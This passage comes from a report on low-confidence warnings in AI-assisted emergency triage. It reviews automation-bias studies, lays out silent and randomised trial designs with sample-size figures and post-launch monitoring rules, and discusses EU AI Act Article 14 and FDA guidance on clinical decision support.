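| Han and colleagues | An evidence card, without a score | No first answer | Gaze, zooming, opening the card, accuracy |
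| Fogliato and colleagues | Whether the AI's output came first, with scores always visible | In the decide-first group, for most findings | Accuracy, revisions, time |

Only Radensky and colleagues varied a low-confidence warning, and they did not record whether anyone re-checked. The two eye-tracking studies recorded where clinicians looked, but neither displayed a confidence score. No hospital log or field study appears to track what clinicians do after a low-confidence match.

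In Fogliato and colleagues' veterinary experiment, radiologists in the decide-first group revised only five of the roughly 9,400 answers that matched the AI's. This gives a rough indication of how much a confidence score can affect answers when the radiologist and the AI already agree. Easy images are less likely to explain this result than the one in Radensky's study, because Fogliato and colleagues deliberately chose X-rays on which experts disagreed. But most of the matches were findings that both the radiologist and the AI called absent, often presumably with high confidence, so the revision rate for low-confidence matches alone could be higher. Radiologists may also have looked again and kept their answers.

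Without better evidence, developers can make a warning look effective by assuming that clinicians respond to it perfectly. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes software that monitors an approved detector of bleeding in the brain and flags cases where a group of other models shows little agreement with it. In one comparison, where 30% of patients had a haemorrhage, the projected relative improvement in accuracy from flagging was 4.7%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.89%. The projection assumes that radiologists correct the mistakes the software flags. If they corrected one in five, the improvement would shrink to about 0.9%, and it would be smaller still if they also changed any correct results to wrong ones.

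In an experiment outside medicine, a warning changed people's judgements of the same evidence. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same student paper with a fictitious report on how much of it AI had written. Teachers told that AI had written 87% of the paper rated its quality, originality and structure lower than those told 7%. On several measures, the effect was stronger when the report also highlighted sentences in red.

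The comparison with triage is loose, because the teachers' report made a claim about the paper, whereas a low-confidence warning concerns the AI's own answer. Du and colleagues also measured ratings and stated intentions, not whether teachers read the paper again. If nurses reacted similarly to a warning, they would change more triage levels out of unease, without going back to the patient. A hospital that counted changed levels as re-checks would then overestimate how often nurses re-checked.

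## Testing and monitoring the warning in a hospital

A hospital could answer most of the open questions about the warning with a randomised trial. The software would log every low-confidence match, show the warning for only some of them, and record what the nurse did next.

A simulation would be cheaper than the trial, but it has to assume the behaviour that the trial would measure. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, estimated that an AI must be right about 89% of the time to keep novice nurses' errors on complex tasks below 10%. The simulation's figures for reliance on the AI came from lay people using a model to predict the results of speed dates. It also counts an error only when a nurse relies on a wrong recommendation, so it omits cases where she reaches a wrong answer herself and the AI then recommends the same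 one. Tajima describes the thresholds as illustrative and calls for tests with nurses.

### Running the software silently first

In a silent trial, the software processes real patients and logs the warnings it would have shown, without showing them to nurses. The log shows how many warnings there would be per shift and which fields are often missing. Once experts have judged a sample of the patients, the hospital can also check how well the scores are calibrated there. If matches below 70% are wrong no more often than matches above it, the hospital can drop the warning before any nurse sees it.

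A silent trial can badly underestimate shared errors, because nurses don't see the AI's level and so can't copy it. In the earlier five-level example, shared errors rose from 30 to 326 per 1,000 when nurses copied the AI's level for 80% of patients.

A second stage can correct for this. The software shows the AI's level as it will in normal use but still holds back the warning. The hospital then learns how many shared errors its nurses make and how many they correct without a prompt. It still doesn't know how they would respond to a warning.

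### A trial that isolates the message

Each low-confidence match would go through the same steps:

1. The nurse selects a level that equals the AI's, and the score is below 0.70. The software logs both levels, the score and the time.
2. The software shows the warning or withholds it, according to a random allocation.
3. The nurse keeps or changes her level, and the software logs the final choice.
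4. Experts decide which level was right, without knowing the allocation, the nurse's levels or the AI's.

Everything on the screen except the warning message has to be the same in both groups, including the confidence score. Otherwise the trial would test the score and the message together. The hospital should also switch off any separate disagreement alert, because such an alert could lead a nurse to reverse a correction.

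The primary outcomes are the share of wrong matches that nurses correct and the share of right matches that they change to wrong ones. Secondary outcomes are the time nurses take to confirm a match, the patient's wait for a doctor, and recorded re-checks, such as a repeated blood pressure reading.

Blinding the experts is difficult because the warning can change what the nurse records. Suppose the warning leads the nurse to ask the man with upper abdominal discomfort about his jaw, and she writes down the answer. Experts reading his record would choose level 2. If he had been in the group without warnings, nobody would have asked, and the same experts might have judged level 3 correct. The trial would then miss the error that the warning is meant to catch. One solution is for a research nurse to ask patients in both groups a standard set of questions soon after triage, and for the experts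 to use only her notes and the original measurements.

Expert mistakes also make the measured effect smaller. If a fifth of the levels that experts called wrong were right, and nurses kept them, a true rise in corrections from 10% to 25% would look like a rise from 8% to 20%. The trial would need about 30% more cases to detect it.

### Randomising cases, clinicians or sites

Randomising by case is the most efficient design in theory, because each nurse works both with and without warnings and can be compared with herself. But what she learns from the warnings also affects how she treats patients whose warnings are withheld. After several warnings about diabetic patients with vague pain, for example, she may start to question all such patients more closely. Corrections then rise in both groups, so the warning looks less useful than it is.

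Contamination can also make the warning look more effective than it is. A nurse who is used to warnings may assume the AI is confident when she doesn't see one. If the software withheld the warning on a low-confidence case, she would be falsely reassured and might check less than she would in a department with no warnings. Telling nurses that the software withholds some warnings at random would help, but it would also change how they interpret the warnings.

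If the hospital randomises by clinician, each nurse either always gets the warning or never does. No nurse can then apply what she learned from warnings to cases without them, though nurses in the two groups can still talk to one another. Randomising by site prevents most of that talk too. It is also the best way to measure delay, because in a shared waiting room a patient whose case has no warning may wait longer while the nurse re-checks someone else's. The drawback is that with only a few departments, the two groups can differ in many ways besides the warning.

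Decisions by the same nurse or at the same site also tend to be similar, so each additional one adds less information. The usual correction is to multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of relevant decisions per nurse or site and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1.

### How many decisions the trial needs

Suppose nurses correct 10% of wrong low-confidence matches without a warning, and the hospital wants to be able to detect a rise to 25%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and wants an 80% chance (the trial's power) of detecting the rise if it is real. The standard formula for the number of wrong matches in each group is

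*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.10)²

The first two numbers correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The result is about 97, and a slightly more exact formula gives 100. In the earlier example of 800 shared decisions among 1,000 patients, a threshold of 0.70 flagged 46 errors. To collect 100 flagged errors at that rate, each group needs 100 / 0.046, or about 2,200 triage decisions.

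The next table adds clustering, assuming a *ρ* of 0.05 and either 10 wrong matches per nurse or 50 per site. These values are invented, and the hospital would have to estimate its own from the second silent stage.

| Unit randomised | Wrong matches per group | Triage decisions per group |
|---|---|---|
| Case, no contamination | 100 | 2,200 |
| Case, with corrections in the unwarned group raised to 15% | 250 | 5,400 |
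| Clinician (15 per group) | 145 | 3,200 |
| Site (7 per group) | 345 | 7,500 |

If clinicians learn even a modest amount from the warnings, randomising by case would require a larger trial than randomising by clinician and would still underestimate the benefit. Randomising by clinician therefore seems the best choice for a first trial, with experienced and junior nurses divided evenly between the groups.

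Detecting the harm takes a larger sample than detecting the benefit. If the warning raised the share of correct matches that nurses change to wrong ones from 2% to 7%, detecting the increase would take about 270 correct matches per group, or 3,600 triage decisions before allowing for clustering. A trial of 2,200 decisions would have less than a 60% chance of detecting it. With the same assumptions about clustering, a trial randomised by clinician would need about 6,400 decisions and 30 nurses in each group. Experts would have to judge roughly 1,500 low-confidence matches across both groups, since nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong.

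A statistically clear success might still not justify the warning. Per 1,000 patients, those two effects would mean 6.9 more wrong levels corrected, 3.7 more correct levels changed to wrong ones, and 120 interruptions. With the earlier values of 100 points for each wrong level and 3 for each interruption, the result is a net loss of 40 points. If correcting a wrong level prevented 300 points of harm and the other values stayed the same, the result would be a net gain of 1,340 points. The hospital should agree on these values before it sees the results.

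### Dismissal rates

The dismissal rate is the easiest figure to report because software records dismissals automatically, but it doesn't show whether the warning leads to more right levels. Suppose two departments each have 120 warnings, and nurses in both dismiss 96 (80%) and change the level after the other 24. In one department, 18 of the changes correct a wrong level and 6 replace a right level with a wrong one, so the department ends up with 12 more right levels. In the other, only 6 changes correct a wrong level and 18 introduce an error, so it ends up with 12 fewer.

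The timing of dismissals is more informative. A nurse who closes the warning within a second has not gone back to the patient first, so if most dismissals in a department are that fast, the warning isn't working. A slow dismissal is much weaker evidence that the nurse did re-check.

### Monitoring after launch

The effect measured in a trial may not last, since nurses get used to warnings and suppliers update models. At the rate in the example, a department that triages 150 patients a day would see about 540 warnings a month. Experts could judge a random sample of these, along with some cases where the nurse and the AI agreed and no warning appeared. Without the second group, the hospital would miss errors that the nurse and the AI both made when the AI's confidence was high.

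| Measure | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Calibration of shared decisions, by site and patient group | Scores that are too high or too low for one group |
| Warnings per shift | About five for a nurse who triages 40 patients, with any sudden change investigated |
| Wrong levels corrected and right levels spoiled | A fall in corrections as nurses get used to the message |
| Speed of dismissal and recorded re-checks | Nurses closing the box unread |

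Monthly results would be too noisy to act on. A monthly sample of 100 warnings would contain about 38 wrong levels, so a true correction rate of 25% could easily be measured as 12% or 38%. Combining three months of samples would narrow the margin to about eight percentage points either way.

The hospital also needs a comparison group, because nurses correct some mistakes unprompted. It could keep withholding the message at random for 10% of low-confidence matches. If experts judged all of these, they would find about 250 wrong levels a year. The contamination described above would affect this group too.

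The hospital should decide before launch what would make it change or remove the warning. A reasonable set of rules might be:

1. After any change to the model or its calibration, switch the warning off and run it silently until the scores have passed a new check.
2. Recalibrate if confidence and accuracy differ by more than five points for any site or patient group with enough judged cases to rule out chance.
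3. Lower the threshold if levels with scores just below it are right more often than the break-even point.
4. Remove the warning if, after a year, its benefits do not outweigh the spoiled levels and the interruptions.

Without the last rule, the hospital would probably never remove the warning. A manager who removed it would risk blame for the next missed heart attack, while nobody gets blamed for keeping a message that wastes a few minutes per shift.

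### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 14 sets no confidence threshold and does not require a low-confidence warning. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

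*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postpones the application of both articles without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by existing product laws, such as medical devices that require an outside assessment. A triage system could belong to both groups, so its supplier would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

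If a supplier put a type and model of system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. A supplier might therefore avoid adding a warning to an older product if the change could bring the whole system under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit Article 14 for medical devices where device law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. It must also publish guidance on suppliers' monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Suppliers of high-risk AI medical devices can now also test them in real-world conditions under the Act, subject to safeguards and the existing rules on device studies. A trial of the warning might therefore need to follow both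 the Act's testing provisions and the device study rules.

### Time to review in the United States

US law excludes some clinical decision support from the definition of a medical device, and so from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions that software must meet to be excluded. One is that it does not analyse medical images, so AI that reads mammograms or chest X-rays is a device. Another is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation and do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

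According to the FDA, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the second of these conditions because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review. The guidance gives no example of a five-level triage tool, but it classes a sepsis alarm and an algorithm that decides whether to transfer stroke patients as devices. Emergency triage software would probably be a device too, and adding a low-confidence warning would not change that because the nurse would have no more time for the review.

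The FDA's reasoning relies on automation bias, which the agency divides into following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. The FDA argues that urgency makes the bias worse, and cites only a 2004 conference paper. The newer pathology experiment offers some support, as average reliance on the AI rose slightly under a ten-second countdown. The warning itself could also lead nurses to fail to act, because they may learn to re-check only when it appears.

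In its guidance, the FDA recommends that less urgent software alert clinicians to missing, corrupted or unexpected data and put the information most relevant to the decision first. The message "Oxygen saturation missing" would help a nurse review the software's recommendation more than a percentage alone would. The guidance deals with which software counts as a device, so following it would not show that a warning prevents errors.

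### Who carries the responsibility

The wording of Article 14 gives fairly strong support for treating the warning as part of human oversight. People find it hard to notice their own automation bias, especially when the AI agrees with them. The warning draws a nurse's attention to that bias during a decision about a particular patient, which a yearly training course cannot do. It also leaves the nurse free to override the AI, as the article requires.

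One objection is that the warning mainly moves responsibility to the clinician. Without it, when a nurse accepts a wrong output, the mistake is partly a failure of the software. With it, the log shows that the software displayed a low-confidence warning and the nurse dismissed it. The supplier can then point to the warning and the hospital to its policy, even though neither gave the nurse the two minutes she needed to go back to the patient. Article 14 makes this easier because it requires that people be able to remain aware of automation bias, and a supplier could argue that any warning meets that requirement, whether or not it reduces errors.

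Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, argue that meaningful oversight takes competence and independent judgement, not just a person formally in the loop. In their view, how reasonable it is to expect professionals to use an AI capability depends on whether it is validated, accessible and part of normal clinical work. By that standard, it would be unfair to expect a nurse to act on an untested warning when she has no time to do so.

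The objection is persuasive when a hospital installs the warning and changes nothing else. But a hospital takes on part of the responsibility itself if it provides time to re-check (four hours per 1,000 patients in the earlier example), lets nurses act on what they find, and uses the logs to improve the design rather than to discipline staff. A hospital that cannot spare the time should show fewer warnings or none, because supporting the people who oversee the AI is the hospital's duty.
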